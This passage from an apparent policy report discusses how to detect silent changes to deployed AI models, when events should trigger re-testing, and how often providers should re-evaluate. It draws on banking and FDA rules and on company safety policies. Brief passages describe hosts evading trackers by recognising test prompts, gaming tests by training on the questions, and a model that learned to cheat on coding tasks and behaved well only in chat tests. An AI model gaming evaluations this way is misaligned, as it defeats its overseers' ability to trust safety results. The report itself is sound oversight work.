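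The next table compares the methods on sets of open models that the researchers had altered slightly. Accuracy is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so random guessing would get 0.5. Cost is for checking one model every hour for a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

| Method | What the API must return | Accuracy | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
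| 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the later study, which used nine models instead of five and a wider range of changes, so it is not exactly comparable to the other rows. The same group designed the benchmark and both trackers. Many of the benchmark's alterations are far too small for a user to notice, which probably explains why model equality testing does so much worse here than in its own simulations. But the difference in cost is too large to depend on these details.

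Log probability tracking found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Hourly tests at the 5% level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms over the same period, so the researchers required a jump of at least 12 standard deviations. They could not confirm most of the changes. Two hosts did not reply to their questions, and two others declined to give details. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints triggered an alarm.

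The border-input study found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public changelog, which showed that the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different, larger one. A single confirmed case is limited evidence, but it shows that the method can detect a real substitution without access to the host's internal systems.

Hosts could evade these trackers by recognising the test prompts and sending them to the original model. They can also make tracking more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there. Cai and colleagues see more promise in secure hardware that certifies which code and weights a server is running. In their test, this reduced a busy server's output by less than 3%, but it works only if the provider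 agrees to install it.

### A changed model is not necessarily less safe

Trackers are useful because they are sensitive, but this also makes their alarms hard to interpret. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a different way of displaying the same tokens, since the probabilities had stayed the same. A tracker would also have raised an alarm for an improvement like the one in OpenAI's model between August and October 2025. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between their distance measure and changes in programming accuracy, with distance explaining about 39% of the variation.

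Readings from inside a model can also change when its behavior has not become worse. Kaplan measured activity in Qwen associated with seeking power and found that it rose steadily with the share of harmful advice in the training data, even when the model's answers looked fine. But training on correct advice alone, which did not make the answers worse, moved this activity about twice as far as adding harmful advice did.

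Some newer methods are designed to identify the change as well as detect it. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test for services that pass requests on to other companies' models. The test also estimates which model is answering and what share of requests has gone to a substitute. A customer would learn much more from these estimates than from an alarm alone, but still wouldn't know whether the substitute is dangerous.

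Only a safety test can show that a model's behaviour has become less safe, and the test has to cover the behaviour that got worse. It makes sense to run a cheap tracker constantly and use its alarms to decide when to run a larger paired test, with reasoning both on and off. Chauvin and colleagues recommend their tracker for roughly this purpose. However, the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is safe. A method that checks only the first token can miss a change that appears late in a long answer, and one that monitors the API can miss a new filter in the chat app.

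### Why test questions wear out

Reusing the same questions makes comparisons more precise, but the questions gradually become less useful. If they are public, they can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then have memorised the answers. A dishonest host can also recognise them. Cai and colleagues describe a host that answers well-known benchmark questions with the model it advertises and all other questions with a cheaper one.

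Reusing test questions can make scores less reliable, even if the questions never leak and everyone is honest. Suppose a team produces ten versions of a model that all fail 2% of the time, tests each on the same 1,140 questions, and releases the one with the best score. If luck affects each version separately, the winner will appear to fail only about 1.4% of the time, but it would still fail about 2% of new questions. Each time the team uses the same test to choose between versions, the score tends to overstate the chosen model's performance a little more.

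In Kaplan's study, for example, Kaplan chose the self-interest trait for the main study partly because it had shown one of the largest shifts in the preliminary run. Kaplan then wrote new questions, and the measured fall shrank from 18 points to 12. Some of that difference is ordinary noise, since the first estimate was very uncertain, but effects chosen for their size also tend to shrink when measured again.

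Training can also improve the kind of behaviour a test measures without improving behaviour in other settings. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved more widely. After safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. New chat questions would not have revealed the problem, so testers sometimes need a new format as well.

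Keeping test questions secret prevents most leakage. A provider can do this internally by hiding the questions from the team that trains the model. This is harder for outsiders because the provider gets a copy of any question they send through its API, so a question may be fully secret only the first time they use it.

Testers can therefore replace some of the questions each time. If a set has 1,000 questions and the tester replaces 250 every quarter, 750 remain for a paired comparison with the previous quarter, more than the 590 needed in the earlier example. If the model does much better on the old questions than on equally difficult new ones, it has probably learned the test. With only 250 new questions, though, the tester can be reasonably sure of detecting this gap only if it is about 5 percentage points or more.

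Testers should keep the retired questions and all the answers. Kaplan kept the models' replies and later had a second AI grader score them on a seven-point scale, without running the models again. While the provider still offers the old snapshot, testers can also put new questions to both versions, which gives a paired comparison on questions neither version has seen. After the provider retires it, they have only the stored answers to compare against.

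## Which events should trigger a re-evaluation

Measuring drift, even precisely, is of little use if nobody has decided what to do about it. A provider that sets its limits after seeing a bad score can easily excuse the score, and one without a list of events that trigger a test may never run the test. Bank supervisors set such limits in advance, with one numerical rule for models that perform badly and another for models that banks want to change.

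### Counting a trading model's misses

Banks with trading businesses use models to estimate their value-at-risk, a loss they should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk is $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on about one trading day in a hundred. Supervisors call each such day an exception. In a year of about 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

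The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, turned this count into a rule in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the past twelve months, and the total puts its model in a green, yellow or red zone. The zone sets a multiplier, which the bank applies to the model's risk figure to calculate how much capital it must hold against trading losses.

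| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Multiplier now | Chance for an accurate model | Chance for a model that covers only 98% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

An accurate model therefore has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone by chance, while a model that misses twice as many days as it should has a 44% chance of staying in it. These figures assume that daily results are independent. No single cut-off would make both errors rare, so the committee created a middle zone for inconclusive results.

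In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound. It might trace the exceptions to one trading desk, or show that they came from an unusually volatile market. If it cannot, the supervisor generally raises the multiplier. In the red zone the increase is automatic, and the bank must start improving the model immediately. The committee allowed one rare excuse, a sudden market shift that causes many exceptions for the same reason.

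The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same counts and calls the middle zone amber. If the bank cannot calculate its result or its value-at-risk for a day, that day counts as an exception. AI companies could usefully copy this rule, so that a provider would have to count a skipped required test as failed.

Providers could copy the zones too. Suppose a provider knows that its model fails 2% of a safety test, and it asks the model 1,140 questions after each update. The Basel Committee starts the yellow zone at the lowest count that an accurate model has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding, and the red zone uses the same rule with 99.99%. Yellow would therefore start at 31 failures and red at 42. An unchanged model would leave the green zone about 6% of the time. If the failure rate had doubled to 4%, the model would stay in the green zone only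 about 1% of the time and land in the red zone nearly three-quarters of the time. The provider could agree beforehand to investigate any yellow result before launch and to withdraw any version that lands in the red zone.

### Sorting changes by their effect

Back-testing detects a bad model only after it has produced bad results. European banks also have to classify each change to a credit-risk model before making it, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014*. The regulation applies to banks that use their own models to calculate risk-weighted exposures, which are loans and other exposures adjusted for risk. A lower total means the bank needs less capital.

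| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Cuts the whole group's risk-weighted exposures for credit by 1.5% or more, or those the model covers by 15% or more | Get the supervisor's approval first |
| Cuts the exposures the model covers by 5% or more | Notify the supervisor at least two months before |
| Anything smaller | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

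Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted exposures, and its mortgage model accounts for €20 billion of them. If a revised model lowers the €20 billion to €19.4 billion, the cut is 3% of the mortgage figure and 0.6% of the total, so the bank can report it afterwards. A cut to €18.8 billion is 6% of the mortgage figure, so the bank must give two months' notice. A cut to €18.4 billion is 1.6% of the total, so the bank needs approval.

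The regulation also lists types of change that need approval or notice regardless of their size. A bank that is unsure how to classify a change must choose the stricter category, and must not split one material change into smaller ones.

Only decreases count towards the thresholds, because a bank gains when its model makes its loans look safer. Limits for AI models, however, should usually apply in both directions. A provider may gain from a model that refuses less, but a model that refuses more can also do harm, for example by turning away someone who needs urgent medical information.

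### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a way to avoid reviewing every update to the AI in a medical device. The maker can submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can later make the changes it covers without a new application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

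1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the way the maker will release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new phone cameras, provided the new version detects at least as many cancers on a reserved set of images. Changing the software to diagnose rashes would be outside the plan. The FDA revised the guidance (2025) in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), lawyers who summarised it, stress that the exemption holds only if the maker makes the changes exactly as the plan describes.

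Most makers of AI devices have not used these plans, according to research reported in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers, who studied plans from 2023 to 2025, called this a missed opportunity. There is also little precedent for chatbots, as the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the agency was still asking for ideas in August 2026, when it published a discussion paper with 26 questions, some about monitoring after release and the general-purpose models inside devices.

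A plan of this type requires the maker to predict its changes, which is much easier for mole-detection software than for a general-purpose model. But an AI provider can predict some of its changes fairly well. It knows that people will keep finding phrases that get past its safety classifiers, and that it will keep updating the classifiers to block those phrases. It could describe this type of update in advance, along with the tests each update must pass and the largest acceptable increase in harmless requests blocked by mistake.

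### Three triggers for AI systems

EU rules and company policies already name some events that call for new tests, but Abraham and Bucknall argue that terms such as "material change" are too vague. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability.** The provider must run a full re-evaluation if a change shifts the model's abilities by more than a set amount, significantly alters what it refuses, or gives it a dangerous ability it did not have before.
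- **Drift.** The provider must update its documentation if answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a set limit. For instance, the model might start to break a required data format more often.
- **Component.** The provider must log and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning allowance or tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens.

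The proposal's thresholds are illustrative, and it does not settle which behaviours matter or how large a shift should count. Someone would have to make those choices before a regulator could apply it.

The proposal sensibly reserves the most demanding duty for the most serious changes. But a provider can't know that a model's abilities have shifted until it tests them, so the test needs a different trigger. A component change would be the natural one, since the provider always knows when it has edited a component, but the proposal requires only disclosure in that case. In July 2025, an xAI update restored old instructions to Grok's prompt, and within hours the chatbot was posting antisemitic messages. Disclosing the change a week later would have helped researchers, but a short test before the update might have prevented the posts.

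All three triggers also depend on a change to the system. None would require a test if teenagers started using a product meant for adults, or if someone published a new way to bypass the safeguards of an unchanged model.

### Letting deployers block an update

A new version of a model might be better overall and still break one product, such as a hospital's triage form. Chishti and colleagues therefore propose that deployers write down what their product needs from the model, group their tests by type of risk, and reject any update that fails. They call these checkpoints compatibility gates.

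In the paper's example, a company uses a model to write code. A new version passes the gate only if more than 95% of its database code passes the tests, all of its structured data has the right format, and none of its code contains a known security fault. Separate limits prevent a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. If the new version fails, the company can rewrite its prompts, change its process or switch to a fallback, and then test again.

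Chishti and colleagues tried part of this by hand on seven Claude models through the chat website. Their 25 prompts covered authentication, data validation and structured output. The authentication and database functions were mostly stable from model to model, but the structured-output tasks were not. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers in extra data. A company whose software expected a particular format could have had an outage after switching to a model that was better on most benchmarks.

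The trial is too small to show that the gates work. It mainly compared different models, and the researchers admit that they chose their thresholds by intuition. With about eight prompts per category and at most five runs of each, a category has at most about 40 answers. Even if none contains a security fault and the answers are independent, the true fault rate could be as high as 7%. A model that truly passes 97% of the database tests would fail the 95% gate about a third of the time. A deployer needs many more prompts before it can rely on such a gate.

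A gate can block a change only if the deployer controls it, as with a switch to a new snapshot. When an alias moves to a new snapshot or the serving software changes, the new behaviour may reach customers before the deployer's tests run. The gate can then only prompt a switch to a fallback.

### A table of events

The table below is this report's own proposal, based on these rules and on the failures at AI companies in 2025 and 2026. No regulator or company has adopted it. It lists the minimum reasonable testing after each event. A bad result should lead to a broader test or a full evaluation.

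| Event | Least test that would suffice | Who runs it | Before or after? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Safety questions put to the old and new versions, with reasoning on and off; tests of dangerous abilities; open-ended testing by experts | Provider, then each deployer on its own tasks | Before |
| Prompt edit | A fixed set of questions plus some hostile and sensitive messages, under the old and new prompts | Whoever writes the prompt | Before, unless the edit is meant to stop harm already under way |
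| Classifier change | If looser, known attacks and new harmful requests; if stricter, harmless requests it might block | Provider or host | Before if looser; within days if stricter |
| New tool | Tasks that use the tool, including actions nobody can undo and files with hostile instructions in them; tests of dangerous abilities with the tool | Whoever connects the tool | Before |
| New user group | New questions based on how the group uses the product, in conversations of realistic length | Deployer, or the provider for its own products | Before a planned launch; otherwise as soon as monitoring reveals the group |
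| Serious incident | An attempt to reproduce the failure, then variations on it in related products | Provider and deployer together | After, but before they restore any feature they switched off |
| Newly found misuse method | The method applied to a standard set of dangerous requests, on every model still in service | Provider | After the discovery, and again on the fix before its release |

A model with new weights needs open-ended testing because it can reveal faults that no fixed test question covers, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. If expert testers have doubts, as OpenAI's did about GPT-4o, the provider should treat those doubts as at least a yellow result.

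Treating looser and stricter classifiers differently follows an idea from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes detailed rules for EU banks. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards On amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would require a bank to give notice before it clearly loosens how it validates its models, but would let it report a clearly stricter method afterwards. The European Commission does not seem to have adopted the draft yet.

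Changes to routing and serving software could add many more rows, because engineers make them constantly. For most of these changes, it should be enough to compare answers from the live servers before and after, using one of the cheap trackers, and to run safety questions only if the answers differ.

For a prompt edit or a classifier change, it is useful to compare the two versions one request at a time. In *RADE* (2026), Abbas, Hassani and Awad suggest recording what the system did with each request, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person, and then measuring the share of requests whose outcome changed:

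D = (requests with a different outcome) / (all requests)

Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the new version of a system answers 10 dangerous ones that the old version declined and declines 10 harmless ones that the old version answered. The refusal rate is unchanged, but D is 2%, and staff need to read only 20 conversations to see what went wrong. D can't detect a harmful change in the content of an answer, so testers still have to grade some of the answers. Abbas and colleagues recommend running every update on new requests as well as the fixed set. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

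### An urgent prompt fix

On a Sunday night in April 2025, OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the model's flattery. This edit is a good test of the table. Under the second row, it could go live before testing because users were already being harmed, but there would probably still have been time for a short test first.

OpenAI has not published how often the model flattered people, so suppose it did so in 40% of conversations that invited flattery, and the new prompt was supposed to reduce this to 15%. By the usual formula, the number of questions needed for each prompt is:

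n = 7.85 × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.40 − 0.15)² ≈ 46

An emergency fix usually targets an obvious fault, and a large effect takes few questions to detect, so about 50 questions per prompt would be enough to show whether the fix worked. With an automated grader, the test should take minutes.

Fifty questions about flattery would not reveal a side effect such as a colder reply to someone in distress. A few dozen sensitive messages could catch a large failure of that kind but not a small one. OpenAI could have released the edit after these quick checks and run the larger comparison on Monday. By then it was already restoring the previous version of the model, which would have needed its own test. Restoring an old version is usually safer than releasing a new one, but the prompt, filters and tools around it may have changed since it last ran.

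The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, now lets banks make many model changes before it investigates them. Since 1 October 2026, banks have been able to make material changes to their credit-risk models shortly after applying, if their own control staff confirm that the new model meets the rules (ECB, 2026). Until the ECB has investigated the model on site, the bank must use risk weights that are at least 98% of the old ones. A bank whose new model lowers its risk weights by 10% can therefore apply only a 2% reduction at first. The ECB can still insist on investigating sensitive cases before the change is made.

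An AI provider could limit an emergency change in a similar way. Until the larger test was complete, the fix could restrict what the system does but could not add tools, admit new users or relax a filter. The fix would expire after perhaps three days if nobody had run the test.

### Small changes that add up

A provider could make many changes that each stay below the threshold but together do serious damage. The European regulation has this weakness. Suppose a bank revises a model four times, and each revision lowers the model's risk-weighted exposures by 4.9%. No revision reaches the 5% that requires advance notice, but together they lower the total by 18%, more than the 15% that would need approval. The ban on splitting one change into several does not help if the four revisions really are separate.

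The EBA's draft would close part of the gap. Banks would have to add up modifications of the same nature, even if they made them at different times. They could still split a change that takes more than a year if they told the supervisor their plan. Unrelated changes made months apart would still count separately.

A provider can detect more of the small changes that add up across updates by comparing each new version with the last fully evaluated version, as well as with the version just before it. Suppose each of ten updates adds 0.3 percentage points to a failure rate that started at 2%. Reliably detecting the first increase would take about 37,000 questions per version. After the tenth update the failure rate is 5%, and reliably detecting the difference from the original would take about 590 questions per version. The total increase can still go unnoticed for several updates.

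Changes can also interact, and OpenAI believes this contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. Providers therefore need to test the complete version they plan to release, even if they have already tested each change separately.

### Gaming the thresholds

Once a threshold has consequences, the firms it constrains have a reason to evade it. A bank can avoid exceptions by overstating its value-at-risk, but it must then hold more capital, which costs money. An AI provider can cheat more cheaply by training its model on the test questions.

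Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly and letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they accept that this would not remove the problem. Another defence is to have some triggers that do not depend on a score. The EBA's draft relies more on numbers than the 2014 regulation does, but it would still require approval for a complete redesign of a model, even if the redesign had no effect on the bank's capital. Similarly, new weights should always trigger a test, however small the provider expects their effect to be.

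Who sets the thresholds also matters. For some changes, such as a new definition of which borrowers are in default, the EBA would let each bank decide how large an effect counts as significant. The bank knows its loans best, but it also benefits from a high threshold. If AI providers set their own thresholds, they should at least publish them before the test, and announce any later change to the thresholds or the test questions before using it. Otherwise a provider could turn a failing result into a passing one by changing the test.

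### Gates that delay repairs

Europe's experience with bank models supports the complaint that strict approval rules delay repairs. According to the EBA (2026), so many model changes needed approval that supervisors fell behind and banks had to wait to correct known faults. Banks' requests for approval triggered more than 90% of the ECB's 74 on-site model investigations in 2025. Supervisors therefore had little time left to look for problems that no bank had reported.

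This is good evidence against requiring an outside body to approve every material change, especially since AI providers change their systems much more often than banks change their credit models. It is much weaker evidence against requiring an hour-long test that the provider runs itself. Nearly everything in the table is that kind of test, and the table lets a provider stop ongoing harm before testing. Routine repairs, such as blocking a newly shared phrase, could go ahead under a plan reviewed in advance.

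The emergency exception could become a loophole, because a company losing customers to a rival may feel that every release is urgent. The exception should therefore apply only when the system is already causing harm or someone is exploiting it. The provider should also keep a public count of the times it uses the exception, because frequent use probably means there is a problem with its ordinary testing.

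## How long to wait between scheduled re-evaluations

Trigger events help only if somebody notices them. A product's users may change too gradually for anyone to notice, and a bug in the serving software may cause no complaints. Scheduled re-evaluations are meant for these cases. Most of the intervals that AI companies have announced apply to reports and don't specify how often the company will test.

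### What companies and laws promise

Twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, treat timing quite differently.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released anything. Each report covers every model then available to the public, plus any internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly. It has 30 days to publish one for an internal model that could pose significantly greater risks than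 those already reported.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, sets a softer deadline. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if any one of these conditions holds:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
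- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

OpenAI also promises an earlier update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Its examples are further training that materially changes what the model can do, riskier uses of the model, and a serious incident. The six-month cycle comes from the European Commission's code, which asks signatories to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with similar exceptions.

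Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets no interval in its rules for assessing risk. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first public release, and later versions only if they are materially more capable and it believes the gain could undermine its case for accepting the risk. In an earlier version, from February 2025, Google DeepMind intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", which doesn't specify an interval. A commentary on the current version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls it an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

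California's SB 53 requires the makers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. OpenAI uses its governance framework for this purpose and reviews it at least every 12 months. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Neither law seems to set a deadline for retesting a model already in use.

| Rule | Interval | Other triggers | Scope | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable or dangerous model | Catastrophic risks from all public models and some internal ones | Voluntary; outsiders check the procedures about once a year |
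| OpenAI's governance framework | Decision every 6 months on updating a report | Material change in capability or use; serious incident | Severe risks; the 6-month decision covers only the most capable models | Written to comply with the EU code and SB 53 |
| Google DeepMind's framework | None for risk assessment | First release; material gain in capability | Severe risks from misuse, automated AI research and misalignment | Voluntary |
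| EU code of practice | Updated report every 6 months, with exceptions | The case for accepting the risk no longer holds | Severe risks from the most advanced models | Companies choose whether to sign, but the AI Act behind the code is law |
| California's SB 53 | Review of the company's framework every 12 months | Release of a new model; serious incident | Catastrophic risks | State law |

These rules deal with disasters. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. The rules would not normally cover a chatbot that flatters its users or encourages their delusions, even if it did so often.

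### A new report may contain old tests

Anthropic's risk reports have to describe the evidence about each model, including evaluations, but the policy does not require new evaluations for each report. A December report could rely on tests from March, which would be reasonable if the model's weights, tools and users had stayed the same. If any of these had changed, the report's date would make the evidence look more recent than it was.

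The information in a report can also be up to 30 days old when the report is published. If the next report follows six months later, readers may by then be relying on a description seven months old. Anthropic promises to keep its safeguards in line with that description or to report noteworthy changes, generally in the next report. A customer might therefore learn of a weakened safeguard several months after the change.

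OpenAI distinguishes more clearly between reports and tests. Apart from any full assessment, it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. The word "may" makes this a weak promise. But OpenAI can hardly know that a model's capabilities have not materially changed without measuring them. The Commission could strengthen the six-month rule considerably by accepting that exception only with a recent test result.

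The exception is also based only on capabilities. A model can become more flattering or more willing to help with dangerous requests while its capabilities stay the same. OpenAI would then have to rely on its other rule, about reasonable grounds, and someone would have to notice the problem first.

Older models have the least protection. Suppose OpenAI releases a model in January and a much better one in June. The January model may then no longer be among the company's most capable, in which case the six-month decision stops applying to it, even though businesses may keep using it for another year. Few trigger events will occur either, because nobody is working on the model any more. Scheduled re-evaluations are most useful for models like this, because their users can change and outsiders can find new ways to misuse them. Anthropic's policy is better on this point because its reports cover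 every public model.

### Why Anthropic gave up testing every three months

Anthropic used to have a testing schedule. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, called for a comprehensive assessment at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It said the delay had produced better evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

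The company explained that the three-month cycle had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing and better methods. The same disclosure offers some support for this. Some of the evaluations had lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step, and leaving these out can make a dangerous model look safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, used a two-stage rule. A preliminary assessment checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. It was if either of these conditions held:

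- Automated tests in risky subjects showed a gain equal to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning as large an improvement as the company would expect from training with four times the computing power.
- Six months of further training and better methods of using the model had accumulated.

If neither condition held, the model needed no further testing. The second condition used six months of calendar time as a proxy for improvements in prompts and tools, because Anthropic had no good way to measure them. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones.

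Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite replaced this six-month rule with risk reports every three to six months. The old rule required a new comprehensive assessment each time, whereas the new one requires only a report, so the change doesn't commit Anthropic to more testing even though the interval can be shorter.

Developers can object, as bank regulators did to fixed dates, that even a six-monthly report isn't based on risk, because the interval is the same for a model that has barely changed as for one that has gained new tools and millions of users. Anthropic's experience supports this objection, though this is one company's account of its own missed deadline.

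The objection is strongest against fixed dates for the tests that take the most expert time. It is much weaker against the EU's six-monthly report, because the exceptions already excuse a model that has not changed. It is also weaker against automated tests, which a company can repeat without taking much of its experts' time and which did not cause Anthropic's trouble.

Rushing can cancel out the benefit of testing more often. Suppose a careful test every six months finds 80% of the faults present, a rushed one every three months finds only half, and a fault that escapes one test has the same chance of being found by the next. If a test finds a share p of faults and the interval is T, a fault lasts on average:

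delay = T × (1/p − 1/2)

This is 6 × (1.25 − 0.5) months for the careful test and 3 × (2 − 0.5) months for the rushed test, which both come to 4.5 months. With the rushed test, the company would run twice as many tests and find faults no sooner.

### Working out an interval

None of the companies has published a calculation behind its interval. A simple one needs only the cost of a test (c), the number of unnoticed harmful changes per month (r), and the harm each one does per month until someone finds it (h). The tester then chooses the number of months between tests (T).

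1. A test every T months costs c/T a month.
2. A harmful change is equally likely to arrive at any time between two tests, so it lasts T/2 months on average before the next test finds it.
3. With r changes a month, the average harm is r × h × T/2 a month.

The average monthly cost is therefore:

cost = c/T + rhT/2

Testing more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

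T = √(2c/(rh))

Suppose a broad safety test costs $50,000, a harmful unnoticed change arrives every two months on average, and each one does $2 million of harm a month. All three figures are invented. The best interval is √(100,000 / 1,000,000), or 0.32 months, which is about 10 days.

| Interval | Testing per month | Harm per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | $214,000 | $117,000 | $331,000 |
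| 10 days | $150,000 | $167,000 | $317,000 |
| 1 month | $50,000 | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| 3 months | $17,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,517,000 |
| 6 months | $8,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,008,000 |

Small departures from the best interval add little to the total cost. Testing weekly costs only about 5% more than testing every 10 days, and doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by 25%. But a provider that tested every six months would lose nearly ten times as much as one that tested every 10 days.

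Tests triggered by known changes allow a longer interval between scheduled tests. If the triggered tests immediately catch 80% of harmful changes, the scheduled tests have to find only the remaining 20%. The rate r falls from 0.5 to 0.1 a month, and the best interval becomes √0.5, or 0.71 months (about 21 days). The total cost of scheduled tests and remaining harm falls from $316,000 to $141,000 a month, so the triggered tests would be worth running as long as they cost less than about $175,000 a month.

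### When the test misses faults

A test that finds only half of the faults may call for shorter intervals. If each test has an independent 50% chance of finding a fault, the average delay is 1.5 × T, according to the formula used for the rushed test. Without triggers, the best interval is then:

T = √(c / (1.5rh)) = √(50,000 / 1,500,000) ≈ 0.18 months

That is about 5.5 days, compared with 10 days for a perfect test. The shorter wait would suit a fault that appears only in some answers, such as Anthropic's compiler bug in 2025, because another run may catch what an earlier one missed.

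A test can also miss a fault because none of its questions cover it, and running the test more often does not help. OpenAI's launch tests missed GPT-4o's sycophancy for this reason. If half of the harmful changes are of this type, the test can detect only the other half, so the rate r falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the best interval for this test rises to about 13 days.

So the same 50% success rate can justify an interval of either 5.5 or 13 days, depending on why the test fails. A provider can get some idea of why by putting known faults into a copy of the model, as Kaplan did with harmful medical advice, and running the test several times. If repeated runs find the fault, more frequent testing will help. If they never do, the provider should spend the money on new questions.

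### What tests cost and how long they take

There seems to be no published dollar figure for a full evaluation of a frontier model. The $50,000 in the example could easily be ten times too high or too low for a particular test. But the interval depends on the square root of the cost, so a tenfold error changes it only about threefold, from 10 days to either 3 days or a month.

Trackers and regression tests are narrow, but they are cheap and quick enough to run more than twice a year.

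A comprehensive assessment takes much longer. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish the testing and make its decision within about a month. The work included showing that the company had identified the most likely threats, testing a version of the model without safety training, and forecasting how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

A slow test adds a cost that changing the interval cannot remove. If every result arrives a month after the test begins, each harmful change lasts at least a month. In the example, this delay adds 0.5 × $2 million × 1, or $1 million a month, more than three times the total cost under the 10-day schedule. A slow test is therefore poor at catching sudden faults. It is better for judging risks that develop slowly or that simpler tests cannot measure.

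OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* divides its tests in a similar way. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a dangerous level. "Deep dives" check those findings with expert testers or laboratory studies in biology. The framework requires the automated tests before every deployment it covers, while the company's safety advisers can request deep dives when they want more evidence.

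OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework, and said that its new system for constant monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The system checks the model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI requires it for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its strongest models, and has applied it since 7 August whenever its Astra model uses tools.

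At that price, a provider that spent $10 million a month running an agent would pay $2 million a month to monitor it, as much as 40 of the $50,000 tests. That is far more than in the main example, where scheduled testing and the remaining harm together cost about $316,000 a month. But if each harmful change did $200 million of damage a month, testing and the remaining harm would cost $3.2 million a month even on the best schedule, about one test a day. Monitoring would then be cheaper if it stopped nearly all of the harm. An agent that can break into other companies' systems could plausibly do damage on the scale of $200 million a month.

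### Rates that nobody knows

The hardest figure to estimate is r, the number of harmful faults per month. Anthropic's public accounts describe six between August 2025 and April 2026, or about 0.7 a month. That is probably too high as a long-run average, because the period counted begins and ends with a fault. The log probability trackers detected about 0.9 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or 0.075 a month, and many of those may have been harmless.

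With the other figures unchanged, the higher rate gives an interval of about 8 days and the lower rate about 24. The two rates measure different things, so the true value could lie outside this range. Still, a ninefold difference in the rate changes the interval only threefold, and even the longer interval is far shorter than six months.

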